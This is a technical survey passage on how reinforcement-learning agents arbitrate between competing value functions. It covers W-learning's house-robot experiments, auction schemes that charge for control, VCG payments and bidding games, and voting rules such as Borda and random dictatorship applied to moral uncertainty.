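The main test of W-learning was a simulated house robot that works as a vacuum cleaner, smoke alarm and security camera. It moves on a grid whose inner walls and doors change from run to run, and people walk through and leave dirt. The robot has to follow strangers and keep out of the family's way, and it must get close to a person to tell whether they are a stranger or family. It also has to return to a plug to recharge and empty its bag. Fires break out at random and spread until the robot moves onto them.

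Humphrys scored all the methods on one overall reward. The robot gained 5 points for putting out a fire, 1 for picking up dirt and 0.1 for reaching the plug. It lost 1 for getting in the way of the family, 0.1 for every step with a fire burning or a stranger unwatched, and a further 0.5 for every step with a large fire. The scores were:

| Method | Points per 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Single Q-learner | 6.285 |
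| Hand-coded program | 8.612 |
| W-learning, partial states | 13.446 |
| Hierarchical Q-learning | 13.641 |
| W-learning, full states | 14.871 |
| Bidding the Q-value | 15.313 |
| Negotiated W-learning | 18.212 |

The hand-coded program followed a strict order of priority, with fires first, then people, then the plug if the bag was full, and then dirt. Hierarchical Q-learning, a method by Long-Ji Lin, trains a separate Q-function for each value, then trains another on the overall reward to learn which value to obey in each state. Humphrys gave this method five values and the four bidding methods eight, adding values for identifying people, staying in the open and following walls.

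The single Q-learner did badly because its task was so large. A complete table would need 10.8 million entries, so Humphrys used small neural networks with ten hidden units each. The two best methods, bidding the Q-value and negotiated W-learning, each needed only 1,440 stored numbers. Humphrys accepts that nothing could beat learning directly from the overall reward, given a full table and unlimited experience. Today's networks are far larger, so the gap between the single learner and the other methods is probably the least informative result about current agents.

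The fairest comparison in the table is between those two, because both stored only small, accurate tables of Q-values and differed only in whether a value bid its Q-value or its loss. Bidding the loss scored almost three points more. Over nearly 40,000 steps, negotiation took 2.3 rounds on average and never more than five of a possible nine.

The two versions that learned their W-values both did worse than bidding the Q-value, but each had a handicap. The partial-state version averaged its losses as described above. The full-state version needed neural networks for its W-values, and a leader's bid could not stay fixed in a network because training on other states changed it. Humphrys therefore let random values lead for 30,000 steps and trained the networks on the stored experience, so each W-value became the average loss over all possible leaders rather than the loss under the leader that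 would actually win.

Humphrys gives another reason why bidding the Q-value did so well. In this world, nearly every goal means moving towards something or away from it. If two moves are almost equally good for one value, they usually go in similar directions, so they are similar for the other values too. Cases like the 1.1 and 0.9 example, where a tiny sacrifice by one value brings a large gain to another, are therefore rare. Humphrys concedes in the *Further work* chapter of the expanded thesis that the world was too simple to separate the two approaches properly.

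Humphrys used the overall reward to tune all four bidding methods, although the values did not learn from it. For each method, a genetic algorithm searched for the reward sizes that made the whole robot score best on the overall reward, and the table gives the best combination found. The single learner and the hierarchical one did not get this tuning.

The overall reward makes a fire worth five times as much as a piece of dirt, but the best tuned rewards for negotiated W-learning were 0.34 for putting out a fire and 0.87 for picking up dirt. When the values bid their Q-values, the best rewards were 1.00 and 0.93. The reward for keeping a stranger in view was 0.60 in partial-state W-learning and 0.08 in the negotiated version. The tuned rewards are therefore settings that make one bidding rule work with one set of rivals, rather than measures of how much each goal matters. The reward for reaching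 the plug was just 0.01 in three of the four best combinations. Humphrys found that the plug value was not needed, at least in the partial-state version, because the other values took the robot past the plug often enough.

### Deep W-networks

In *Deep W-Networks*, Hribar, Hackett and Dusparic (2022) extended W-learning to deep networks by giving each value a deep Q-network and a second network that estimates its W-value. They tested the method on two standard problems with conflicting objectives, deep sea treasure and multi-objective mountain car. In the first, a submarine can reach a small treasure quickly or a larger one after a longer trip. Deep W-networks did better than an ordinary deep Q-network, and in both problems they found the Pareto front, the set of outcomes where improving one objective means worsening another.

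Rosero and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimisation in Autonomous Systems*, applied the method to a web server that can change its own configuration while it runs. They compared it with two single-objective methods, a deep Q-network and a simple learner that usually picks the best configuration so far and occasionally a random one. Deep W-networks performed about as well overall and better on some measures, which is useful for engineers who would rather not fix weights in advance. However, neither baseline was another way of arbitrating between Q-functions, so the study provides little evidence on whether losses make better bids than other quantities would. Deep W-learning performed badly in a 2026 comparison with auction methods.

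### Stakes, scale and compromise

W-learning is very sensitive to stakes, and Humphrys regards this as its main advantage over adding up Q-values. He gives an example with seven values and two actions. Value 1 has Q-values of 10 and 0 for the two actions, and the other six each have 3 and 5. The sums are 28 and 30, so an agent that adds Q-values takes action 2. W-learning takes action 1, because value 1 stands to lose 10 and each of the others only 2. Humphrys worries that such a large gap suggests a state the agent cannot get back to, so adding Q-values may make value 1 lose its goal permanently because of six minor preferences.

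On its own, this is not a strong objection to adding Q-values. If the Q-values are correct and share a scale, the 0 already includes everything value 1 will miss later, and 30 is still more than 28. The objection is stronger for own-control Q-values, which Humphrys used, because the agent may be unable to achieve all six 5s at once. In the thesis, Humphrys calls a sum of such Q-values meaningless.

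W-learning's focus on single losses can also do harm. Humphrys gives an example with four values and four actions. Action 4 is worth 0.99, 0.99, 0 and 1 to the four values, a total of 2.98. Action 3 is worth 1 to value 3 and nothing to the others. If the agent starts from action 4, value 3 loses 1 and takes the lead. The other three then lose 0.99, 0.99 and 1, but none can win the lead back because that requires a loss greater than 1. Humphrys replies that several values will rarely face a disaster in the same state. That may hold for a robot with largely unrelated goals, but it is less convincing for moral theories, since the same decision may be serious under all of them.

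The experiments do not settle the matter. The thesis describes two collective methods, one that maximises the sum of Q-values and one that minimises the sum of losses, but it never tested either, and it lists them among the methods it does not expect to be interesting. When the values share their actions, the two are in fact the same method:

Σ_i [ Q_i(s,a_i) − Q_i(s,a) ] = Σ_i Q_i(s,a_i) − Σ_i Q_i(s,a)

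The first sum on the right does not depend on a, so minimising the left side is the same as maximising the last sum. The expanded thesis still describes the collective methods as untested, and adds that a good test would need a world with states the agent cannot recover from. The rule that directly minimises the largest loss was also untested, although the house robot's values shared their actions and Humphrys expected this rule to beat negotiation.

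W-learning can choose a compromise action only if at least one value ranks it first. This restriction also prevents the stalling that Laroche and colleagues found in agents that add Q-values learned as if each value alone controlled the agent, because no value ranks waiting first when it could move toward its goal.

A W-learning agent also tends to keep pursuing a goal it has started. If a value is one step from a reward of 1 and would be delayed by one step if another value chose the action, its loss is 1 − γ. If it is two steps away, the loss is γ − γ², or γ(1 − γ). With the discount factor of 0.6 that Humphrys used, the bids are 0.4 and 0.24, so a value becomes harder to interrupt as it approaches its goal. If progress towards one goal undoes progress towards another, Humphrys expects the agent to finish the first before it starts the second. In *Summary*, Humphrys places W-learning between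 bidding the Q-value, which never gives way to a second goal, and the collective methods, which may leave every goal half done.

W-learning handles differences in reward scale no better than adding raw Q-values does, because multiplying all of a value's rewards by ten also multiplies its losses by ten. In the ant world, for example, the combination of rewards that was best at finding food gave 0.17 for shaking off a predator, and the predator value won 16% of the states. The combination that was best at avoiding predators gave 1.23, and the predator value won 49%. The other two rewards were almost the same in both. Humphrys points out that the share of states is a crude measure of influence, since a few states may matter more than all the rest.

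Exaggeration helps a value win for the same reason. *Further work* considers a robot that generates new values at random during its life, and concludes that a new value with very large differences between its rewards could take over the robot until an even stronger one replaced it. Smaller increases do less damage. A value that becomes somewhat stronger first wins states where its rivals have little to lose, and a change of leader may bring back a value that had stopped competing because the old leader's actions served it well.

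Dividing each loss by the standard deviation of the value's Q-values in that state would remove the bid's dependence on reward scale. Multiplying the rewards by c would then multiply both the loss and the standard deviation by c, leaving the bid unchanged. Humphrys knew this but decided against it because he wanted the designer to be able to make a value stronger or weaker by changing its rewards, since a useful robot needs some goals to count for more than others.

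That choice makes sense when the designer has an overall score to tune against, as with the house robot. A designer who is unsure which of several moral theories is right has no such score, because the theories may not share a scale. The thesis mentions tuning by hand, by slowly raising a value's rewards until it starts to win in the one or two states where winning is essential. This needs no formula for the overall score, but someone still has to judge which states those are.

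## Auctions in which a bid costs the bidder something

A W-value can be too high, but not through strategic exaggeration, because a fixed rule computes it from the Q-function without considering whether a higher number would win more often. The same is true of an agent that bids its Q-values or adds them up. In such agents, exaggeration has to come from a designer who inflates the rewards of one value. If each value's bid is instead learned by reinforcement learning, as its actions are, training can also produce exaggeration, because a higher bid brings that value more control and therefore more reward.

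If bids are free, nothing deters overbidding. Suppose control is worth 6 to one value and 4 to another, and bids can go up to 10. Neither value loses anything by bidding 10, so both do, and a coin toss decides which gets control. The bids then don't show how much control is worth to either value. When Shabadi and Mallik made bids free in their cat-feeding robot, every policy overbid and the robot's score fell.

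### Charging for control

Shabadi and Mallik's remedy is to subtract a penalty from the bidder's reward. Each policy outputs an action and a bid between 0 and a cap β. The highest bidder controls the agent for τ steps, and then all the policies bid again. A random draw settles ties. The penalty for a bid of b is ρb, where the coefficient ρ lies between 0 and 1. Under *Winner-Pays*, it applies only to the winner, while under *All-Pay* it applies to every bidder. Nobody receives the amount subtracted. The penalty affects only the rewards the policies learn from, not the agent's final score.

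The policies are now players in what Shabadi and Mallik call a Markov bidding game. They study its Nash equilibria, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. What a policy should be willing to pay depends on its control gain:

G_i(s) = V_i^win(s) − V_i^lose(s)

V_i^win(s) is policy i's expected total reward from state s onwards if it controls the next τ steps. V_i^lose(s) is its expected total reward if the rival that would be worst for i controls them. Both definitions assume equilibrium play after those τ steps.

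Control gain is similar to the loss that a value bids in W-learning, but W-learning assumes that the value will regain control on the next step. Control gain avoids this illusion of control by accounting for later rounds that the policy will lose, and it also includes the charges the policy will pay in those rounds. However, W-learning measures the loss under the actual leader, while control gain uses the worst rival, even one with no chance of winning.

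### Who wins

Winner-Pays bids are whole numbers. Shabadi and Mallik state that the policy with the largest control gain wins in every pure Nash equilibrium (one without randomised bids) if two conditions hold:

- the highest possible bid costs more than any policy's control gain, so ρβ > G_j for every j
- the largest gain exceeds the second largest by more than ρ, the cost of raising a bid by one

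For example, three policies might have gains of 6, 4 and 1. A penalty of ρ = 0.5 per unit bid and a cap of β = 13 satisfy both conditions, since the highest allowed bid incurs a penalty of 6.5 and the top two gains differ by 2. In one equilibrium, the bids are 8, 7 and 0. The first policy incurs a penalty of 4 for a gain of 6. To outbid it, the second policy would have to bid 9 and incur a penalty of 4.5, which is more than its gain of 4.

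The published proof shows that the top policy would raise its bid if a rival outbid it, but the proof does not account for ties. Suppose the two largest gains are 4.75 and 4, again with ρ = 0.5. They differ by more than ρ, yet it is an equilibrium for both policies to bid 8, and the top policy then wins only half the time. Its expected net gain is 0.375, half of 0.75, while bidding 9 would bring it only 0.25. Such ties cannot occur if the two largest gains differ by more than 2ρ, as they do in the example with gains of 6, 4 and 1.

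The All-Pay theorem allows any real-valued bid up to the cap. It requires at least three policies, with one gain strictly the largest and another strictly the second largest. No pure equilibrium exists in this case, because any predictable bid invites a rival either to beat it narrowly or to save its money. There is a unique equilibrium in randomised bids, in which the top policy wins with probability

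1 − G₂ / (2G₁),

where G₁ and G₂ are the two largest gains. For gains of 6, 4 and 1, this is 1 − 4/12 = 2/3.

The equilibrium comes from *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996). The first policy picks a bid at random, with every cost between 0 and 4 equally likely. The second bids 0 a third of the time and otherwise picks a bid the same way as the first. The third always bids 0. If the second policy's bid costs x, it wins with probability x/4, which is worth x to it, so it breaks even whatever it bids. If the first policy's bid costs x, it wins with probability 1/3 + x/6, which is worth 2 + x to it, so it nets 2 after paying x, whatever it bids. The first policy wins whenever the second bids 0 and half of the other times, so its probability of winning is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. The cap must allow bids that cost 4, a condition the theorem doesn't state.

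All-Pay therefore gives control to the wrong policy fairly often, even in equilibrium. In this example, the winner's average gain is 5.33, compared with 6 under Winner-Pays. The outcome is also less predictable when gains are equal. Baye and colleagues show that there are infinitely many equilibria if three or more bidders tie for the highest gain, or if one bidder has the highest gain and two or more tie for the second highest.

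In one special case, the Winner-Pays auction makes the same choice as the least-slack rule, a standard scheduling rule. Suppose the goals don't move, each has a deadline, and the agent moves without randomness. A goal's slack is the time left before its deadline minus the travel time. If only one goal has slack no longer than a control window, the least-slack rule serves that goal first. Shabadi and Mallik show that the auction does too, provided that the penalty for missing a deadline exceeds every goal's reward by more than ρ.

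### The cat feeder and two Atari games

Shabadi and Mallik tested the auctions in three environments. In the first, a robot moves on a 30-by-30 grid among eight wandering cats. A cat's policy earns 50 if the robot reaches that cat within 200 steps and loses 50 otherwise. The robot's score is the number of requests it serves minus the number that expire. The other two environments are the Atari games Assault and Air-Raid, in which each enemy ship has its own policy. The table gives average scores over ten random seeds, with standard deviations in brackets.

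| Method | Cat Feeder | Assault | Air-Raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-Pay | 72.52 (4.23) | 576.64 (43.19) | 3870.45 (76.72) |
| Winner-Pays | 49.44 (4.19) | 556.05 (29.23) | 3902.55 (90.44) |
| Deep W-learning | −10.27 (2.38) | 310.80 (159.54) | 2438.38 (625.97) |
| Best single policy | −14.15 (41.88) | 358.60 (25.99) | 3549.33 (1170.14) |

The gap between the auction policies and the single policy is clearest in the Cat Feeder. Only the auction policies had an attention module there, which condenses any number of requests into a fixed-length summary. But Winner-Pays scored 51.72 without the module, so the module does not explain why Winner-Pays beat the single policy. The module matters more when comparing the two auctions, because All-Pay averaged only 37.72 without it, with a standard deviation of 50.32.

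Each auction policy also earned a small reward for approaching its assigned cat. A single policy has no assigned cat, so Shabadi and Mallik tried rewarding it for approaching the nearest cat in one version and the cat whose request would expire soonest in another. The score of −14.15 comes from the nearest-cat version. They suspect that, with a single policy, it was hard to determine during training which action had earned which reward.

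The Atari results provide less evidence about bidding. In Assault, the policies usually bid 0, so a random draw often decided which one took control. Shabadi and Mallik explain that this is good enough because the ships do not expire. The advantage over a single policy in that game probably comes from dividing up the task. In Air-Raid, the single policy's scores varied so much between seeds that its average is not clearly worse.

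Deep W-learning did badly in all three environments. Shabadi and Mallik argue that the losses it used as bids were too small to be a useful signal, because the tasks were long and all the objectives had similar Q-values. The arithmetic supports this. With the Cat Feeder's discount factor of 0.99, delaying a reward of 50 by one step lowers its discounted value by at most 0.5, and W-learning does not count the further loss from losing several rounds in a row. However, the comparison confounds the kind of bid with the learning algorithm, because deep W-learning used deep Q-networks while the auction policies used proximal policy optimisation.

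The theorems do not explain the scores either. The Winner-Pays theorem requires the penalty for the highest bid to exceed any control gain. In the Cat Feeder, bids were capped at 6 and the penalty coefficient was 0.1, so the highest penalty was 0.6, while feeding a cat was worth 50. The highest penalty was also 0.6 in Assault, where destroying a ship was worth 10. If two policies each have a gain of 50, both should bid 6 and leave the result to chance. The penalty can still matter in the many rounds where little is at stake, which may be why removing it did so much harm. Large penalties also hurt, because policies then mostly stopped bidding.

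The objectives in these experiments were alike in that every cat was worth the same. The policies shared one neural network, and each copy received its own target as an input. Policies trained with eight cats still performed well with fourteen. But because all the rewards were on the same scale, the experiments do not show how the auction would handle values without a common scale, such as finding food and avoiding a wolf, or two moral theories with different units.

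### What the charge does not prevent

Shabadi and Mallik say that their penalties implement truthful bidding, meaning that a policy bids high only if the reward it earns outweighs the penalty. Auction theorists use the word more strictly, for auctions in which every bidder does best by bidding exactly what winning is worth to it, whatever the others do.

Winner-Pays does not meet the stricter standard. In the example with gains of 6, 4 and 1, a truthful first policy would bid 12, because that bid costs 6, the same as its gain. In the equilibrium above it bids 8, just enough to deter the second policy from outbidding it. There are also equilibria in which the first policy bids 9, 10 or 11 and the second bids one less. In the last of these, the second policy bids 10, which would cost it 5 if it won, more than its gain of 4. Because it loses, it pays nothing for exaggerating. Under All-Pay,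 the third policy bids 0 although its gain is 1. The theorems concern which policy wins, and an observer cannot infer the gains from the bids.

Charging for bids also does not correct for inflated rewards, because the bidder pays the charge out of the same rewards. Like W-learning, the auction is therefore not scale-invariant. Suppose the designer of the second policy triples its rewards, which raises its gain in a single round from 4 to 12. Under All-Pay, its chance of winning rises from 1/3 to 1 − 6/24 = 3/4. Under Winner-Pays, it wins every time if the cap is high enough. Baye and colleagues point out that a bidder with a higher valuation behaves exactly like one whose bids are cheaper, so tripling a policy's rewards has the same effect on the round as charging it a third of the price.

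### Second-price auctions

A second-price auction, also called a Vickrey auction, is truthful in the strict sense, at least when bidders care only about whether they win. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose two policies would gain 6 and 4 from winning, and bids are in the same units. The first policy bids 6, pays 4 and keeps 2. Bidding 10 would not change this, but if the rival bid 8, it would mean paying 8 for a gain of 6. Bidding less than 6 never lowers the price and risks losing a round worth winning. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes the principle in reinforcement learning terms as a reward that does not depend on the bidder's own report.

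Honest bidding is the safest strategy in a second-price auction, but a learning algorithm may not find it. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, built agents out of such auctions, with each bidder standing for an action. The winner acts, collects the immediate reward and, in longer tasks, also receives a payment from the next winner. They point out that if winning is worth 1 to one bidder and 2 to another, bids of 100 and 0 respectively are an equilibrium, even though the bidder that values winning less wins. That bidder pays nothing and the other would have to pay 100 to take over, so neither can gain by changing its bid.

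One solution is to give every bidder a duplicate. Winning is worth the same to the duplicate, so a bidder that exaggerates risks having to pay more than winning is worth. In a test with four actions that had rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, bids were closer to these rewards in a second-price auction with duplicates than with first-price payments, with no payments, or in a second-price auction without duplicates. The second-price auction with duplicates also led to the best choices of action. All the bidders were parts of one task with one overall reward, so the test did not involve conflicting values.

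### When losers care who wins

Inside an agent, which rival wins affects how well a losing value is satisfied. *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2005) explains how this kind of dependence undermines the second-price auction, using the example of firms bidding for a patent. A firm will pay more to keep the patent from a dangerous competitor than from a harmless one, so how much winning is worth to it depends on who it expects to win otherwise. As a result, there may be several equilibria with different winners.

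The three-value example from W-learning, in which each value proposes the action with its own number, shows the same problem.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Value 2 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Value 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Sum | 6 | 5 | 9 |

In a second-price auction, bids of 0, 1 and 4 from values 1, 2 and 3 are an equilibrium. Value 3 wins and pays 1, because if it dropped out, value 2 would win and value 3 would get nothing. Bids of 3, 5 and 0 are also an equilibrium. Value 2 wins and pays 3, because if it dropped out, value 1 would win and value 2 would get nothing. So the agent may take either action 3, which has the highest sum, or action 2, which has the lowest.

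Control gain avoids the ambiguity by always assuming the worst rival, but this can produce the wrong winner. The gains here are 3, 5 and 4, so value 2 wins under Winner-Pays if the penalty coefficient is small enough. If value 1 were absent, the other two gains would be 1 and 4, and value 3 would win. Adding value 1 therefore changes the action from 3 to 2, even though value 1 loses the auction.

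Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1999), in *Multidimensional Mechanism Design for Auctions with Externalities*, describe such a bidder by a separate payoff for each possible winner. A single bid cannot convey all of these. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism can use them, and Jehiel and Moldovanu note that it still maximises the total payoff when losers care who wins. In an agent, every value would report a number for every action, and the arbitrator would take the action a* with the largest sum. Value i then pays the amount by which its presence makes the others worse off:

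payment_i = max_a Σ_{j≠i} Q_j(s,a) − Σ_{j≠i} Q_j(s,a*)

In the example, a* is action 3. Without value 2, the agent would take action 1, which is worth 6 to the other two values combined, while action 3 is worth 5 to them, so value 2 pays 6 − 5 = 1. The other two pay nothing, because action 3 would still have the largest sum, or tie for it, if either were removed. Value 1 could get action 1 by exaggerating, but it would then pay 8 − 3 = 5 for an action worth only 2 more to it than action 3.

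The mechanism chooses the same action as adding up the Q-values, so it can choose a compromise action. The payments only remove the incentive to misreport the Q-values. The mechanism would also overcome a limitation that Shabadi and Mallik acknowledge in their auction, where one urgent goal can override many milder ones. Suppose one cat alone in a corner has a control gain of 6, and three cats in the opposite corner have gains of 4 each. The auction sends the robot to the single cat because 6 is greater than 4, although the other three gains add up to 12. Shabadi and Mallik suggest taking the urgency of groups into account, perhaps through majority voting.

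Like any sum of Q-values, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves choice depends on reward scale. If a designer multiplies value 1's rewards by ten, the sums become 33, 5 and 18, and the agent takes action 1. Value 1 still pays 5, but its improvement is now worth 20 in its scaled-up units. Garrido-Merchán lists another drawback, that the payments do not balance. This is a serious problem with real money, but less so when the payments are only numbers in a training signal.

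If the arbitrator can read the Q-functions directly, it can add them up without any payments. Payments become useful when whoever supplies the numbers could gain by misstating them. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a case where several groups each supply a reward function for training a shared language model. The rewards cannot be negative, and each group's must either sum to 1 or have a maximum of 1, so no group can scale up all its rewards. A group can still gain by understating how much it likes its least favourite answer, which makes its preferences look more polarised. Sun and colleagues prove that some misreport of this kind beats honesty, whatever the other groups report, as long as the group's rewards are not all equal and the lowest is above zero.

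Payments of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves type make honesty the best strategy again. This works because the groups pay with money, which keeps its value when a group misreports its rewards. A robot's FindFood policy can give up only its own reward, and a programmer who inflates that reward loses nothing.

### Budgets instead of charges

Another way to make bids costly is to give each policy a limited budget in a separate currency. *Auction-Based Scheduling* (Avni, Mallik and Sadhukhan, 2023) does this for two policies whose budgets add up to 1. At every step, the higher bidder chooses the next move and pays its bid to the other policy. Each policy has a goal that is either met or not, such as reaching one of a set of places. Each goal has a threshold budget, and a policy with more than this can guarantee its goal however the other policy bids. If the two thresholds add up to less than 1, the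 designer can divide the money so that the agent achieves both goals.

In one of their examples, an agent moves from a to either b or e. From b it can move to c or d, and from e it can move to f or g. The first policy must reach c, d or g, and the second must reach d or f.

- The first policy needs a little over 1/4. It bids 1/4 to go to b, where either next move suits it. If it loses, it receives at least 1/4 from its rival, so it has more than half of the money and can win the move from e to g.
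- The second policy needs a little over 1/2. It has no preference about the first move, so it bids 0, and then bids 1/2 to reach d or f.

Together they need just over 3/4. The agent goes to b and then to d, which satisfies both. A fixed order of turns could fail, because if the second policy chose the first move and the first policy chose the next, the agent might go from b to c.

Overbidding is costly in this scheme because the rival receives the money and can use it later. Inflating a reward has no effect, since the goals are all-or-nothing and the currency is separate from the reward. Influence depends on the initial budgets, which the designer sets openly. Nash voting uses budgets in a similar way for moral theories. However, a policy cannot express that one outcome is slightly better than another. The method also needs a complete map of the possible moves, whereas the policies in the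 cat feeder learn from experience.

The thresholds can also add up to 1 or more, because each is calculated for a hostile rival. In a second example, both thresholds are 1/2, so no division of the money gives both policies enough. Both thresholds fall to 1/4 if they are calculated on the assumption that neither policy will make moves that defeat its own goal. Asadi, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Bidding Games*, lower thresholds in another way, by giving one policy permanent control of certain states. Deciding whether a limited number of such states is enough is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, but they report that standard optimisation software solves the problem efficiently in practice.

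The guarantees are more complicated when outcomes depend on chance. *Bidding Games on Markov Decision Processes with Quantitative Reachability Objectives* (Avni, Kurečka and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single threshold with a relation between a policy's budget and its probability of success. In one small example, a budget between 0.5 and 0.75 guarantees a success probability of 0.5, and a budget between 0.75 and 0.875 raises it to 0.75.

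Until 2026, the theory covered only two bidders. *Multi-Player Discrete-Bidding Games; Determinacy, Equilibria, and Complexity* (Avni and Murra, 2026) extends it to any number of bidders with whole-number budgets, where the winner divides its payment among all the others. A single budget threshold no longer determines whether a player can win, because the outcome also depends on how the rivals' money is divided. In one example, a player with 3 of 11 coins must win one of two auctions against two allied rivals. It fails if the rivals have 4 coins each but succeeds if one of them has all 8. Working out which side can win is also much harder than with two bidders. Avni and Murra prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it takes an enormous amount of time.

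## Voting by rankings, by lottery and in a moral parliament

An agent can avoid the problem of scale, which charging for bids does not solve, by using only the order of its Q-values. Changing a value's units does not change that order, so any vote that uses only rankings is scale-invariant. But a ranking does not show how much better one action is than another under a given value.

### Turning Q-values into votes

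A vote can consist of a first choice, a full ranking, or a ranking with intensities. Adding up Q-values uses the intensities. A plurality vote uses only first choices. If the values are moral theories with credences C_i, each action scores the total credence of the theories that rank it first:

P(s,a) = Σ C_i × (1 if a has the highest Q_i in state s, otherwise 0)

A Borda count uses the full ranking:

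B(s,a) = Σ C_i × (number of actions theory i ranks below a − number it ranks above a)

In both cases the arbitrator takes the action with the highest score. With a weight of 0.5 for each value, the bunny's three possible first steps score as follows.

| First step | FindFood | AvoidWolf | Plurality | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0.80 | −0.80 | 0.5 | 0 |
| West | −0.19 | 0.19 | 0.5 | 0 |
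| North | 0.305 | 0.091 | 0 | 0 |

North has the highest sum of Q-values, but it gets no votes under plurality and ties with the other two actions under Borda. If one value has even slightly more weight, its favourite wins under both rules. This happens whenever two values rank three actions in opposite orders. The middle action's Borda score is then always 0, whether it is nearly as good as the best or nearly as bad as the worst. Borda can produce the compromises it is known for only when there are more values or more actions.

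Both votes were first used in reinforcement learning to combine several learners working on the same task. *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* (2015) credits Wiering and van Hasselt with doing so first, in 2008. They ranked actions by each learner's probability of choosing them, while the 2015 paper ranked them by Q-value, partly to stop learners with large rewards from dominating. *Unifying Ensemble Methods for Q-learning via Social Choice Theory* (2019) later described such ensembles in terms of social choice theory, which studies how groups turn individual preferences into one decision. *Multiple Weaks Win Single Strong* (2025) criticised fixed voting rules as unable to adapt to changing conditions and had a language model choose among the learners instead.

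Results from these ensembles carry over poorly to an agent with several values. When all the learners are trained on the same reward, disagreement means that some of their estimates are wrong, and a majority is evidence about which action is best. But FindFood and AvoidWolf can favor different actions even when both estimate their own action values accurately.

### MacAskill's case for the Borda count

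Some moral theories may only rank options. Under such a theory, lying might be worse than breaking a promise, with no fact about how much worse. William MacAskill's 2016 article *Normative Uncertainty as a Voting Problem* proposes treating these theories as voters and combining their rankings with a Borda count weighted by the credence in each theory. Most of the article reappears in MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's *Moral Uncertainty* (2020).

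*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) includes a case that helps to compare this with simpler rules. Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. She enjoys the pie most and the curry least. She is unsure whose welfare counts, and she has some credence in an absolute ban on eating pork.

| Theory | Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
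| Only human welfare counts | 40% | Pie, linguine, curry |
| Vertebrates count too | 30% | Linguine, curry, pie |
| All animals count | 10% | Curry, linguine, pie |
| Never eat pork | 20% | Linguine and curry equal, pie last |

Newberry and Ord state only which dishes each theory permits, so the lower places in the second and third rows are assumptions. If Kira follows the theory she finds most likely, a rule known as My Favourite Theory, she eats the pie, even though she gives 60% credence to theories that forbid it. The Borda scores are −0.4 for the pie, 0.8 for the linguine and −0.4 for the curry. The linguine would still win if the third theory ranked the pie second.

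The main alternative to Borda that also uses full rankings is a Condorcet method, which compares actions two at a time and picks any action that beats all the others. MacAskill objects that under these methods, becoming more confident in a theory can make an agent stop choosing the action that theory ranks highest. This cannot happen with Borda if the other theories lose credence proportionally. Each action's new score is then a weighted average of its old score and its score under the theory that gained credence, so an action that was highest on both stays highest.

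Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, objects that Borda seems to add intensities that these theories lack, since it counts every step down a ranking as equally large. The result also depends on how the options are divided, for example whether leaving a room by either of two doors counts as one action or two, which makes Borda sensitive to irrelevant alternatives. To fix this, MacAskill gives each option a size, so that splitting an option does not increase its total weight, but Tarsney doubts that there is a natural way to assign sizes. Tarsney prefers a Condorcet method called the McKelvey uncovered set, which rules out an option only if another defeats it in a particularly strong sense.

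A more basic difficulty for a reinforcement learning agent is that a theory that only ranks options has no rewards to add up and average into a Q-value. A theory that can supply a Q-function already has intensities of preference, which Borda discards. Ecoffet and Lehman mention that Borda scores could be used as the rewards of an ordinal theory. But the scores depend on which actions are available in each state, so it is unclear what their sum over many steps would mean. The best reason to use Borda on Q-values is therefore that it removes the theories' units.

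### What rankings leave out

Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in one theory and 0.4 in another, and must choose between two actions that the theories rank in opposite order. The lower-ranked action is worse by 1 under the first theory and by 1,000 under the second. A ranking of two actions shows only which is better, so plurality, Borda and Condorcet methods, with votes weighted by credence, all choose the action that the first theory ranks higher. They would choose the same action if the 1 and the 1,000 were swapped.

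Even without a common scale, one decision can matter much more than a typical decision by a theory's own standards, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) point out in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*. Ignoring these differences can lead to outcomes that are worse by every theory's standards. This answers the possible objection that comparing 1 with 1,000 assumes a common scale, which ranking votes are meant to do without.

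Take three equally credible theories and three independent yes-or-no decisions. The table shows what each theory gains from a yes, compared with a no.

| Decision | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −3 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Second | 1 | −3 | 1 | Yes |
| Third | 1 | 1 | −3 | Yes |
| Total | −1 | −1 | −1 | |

The agent says yes each time, and the overall result is worse under every theory than if the agent had said no each time. Policy-following Q-values do not prevent this, because no decision affects the others. Adding up the Q-values would lead the agent to say no in all three cases.

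This is an instance of a more general problem. As Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, an agent that follows its favourite theory can make a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory it has any credence in, than the opposite series. Gustafsson extends the argument to Borda and to other approaches that avoid comparing theories' units.

### Random dictatorship

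An agent can also choose by lottery. Under random dictatorship, the arbitrator draws one theory at each decision, with probability equal to its credence, and takes the action that theory ranks first. This method does well on several of the five tests. It is scale-invariant, and adding an action makes no difference unless some theory ranks it first. Misreporting a theory's top action also cannot produce a better result by that theory's ranking, because the report matters only if the arbitrator draws that theory, and the arbitrator then takes the reported action.

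However, Ecoffet and Lehman describe two serious faults. One is that a random dictator can never choose a compromise. Suppose one theory scores three actions 0, 99 and 100, and another scores them 100, 99 and 0. If the theories have equal credence, the lottery averages 50 under each, while the middle action scores 99 under both.

The other fault is that a lottery will eventually obey a fringe theory if the agent repeats it often enough. Ecoffet and Lehman imagine a theory so hostile to technology that it favours shutting down the internet forever. With a credence of 0.1%, it has a small chance of winning any single draw, but over 1,000 steps the chance that it wins at least once is

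1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

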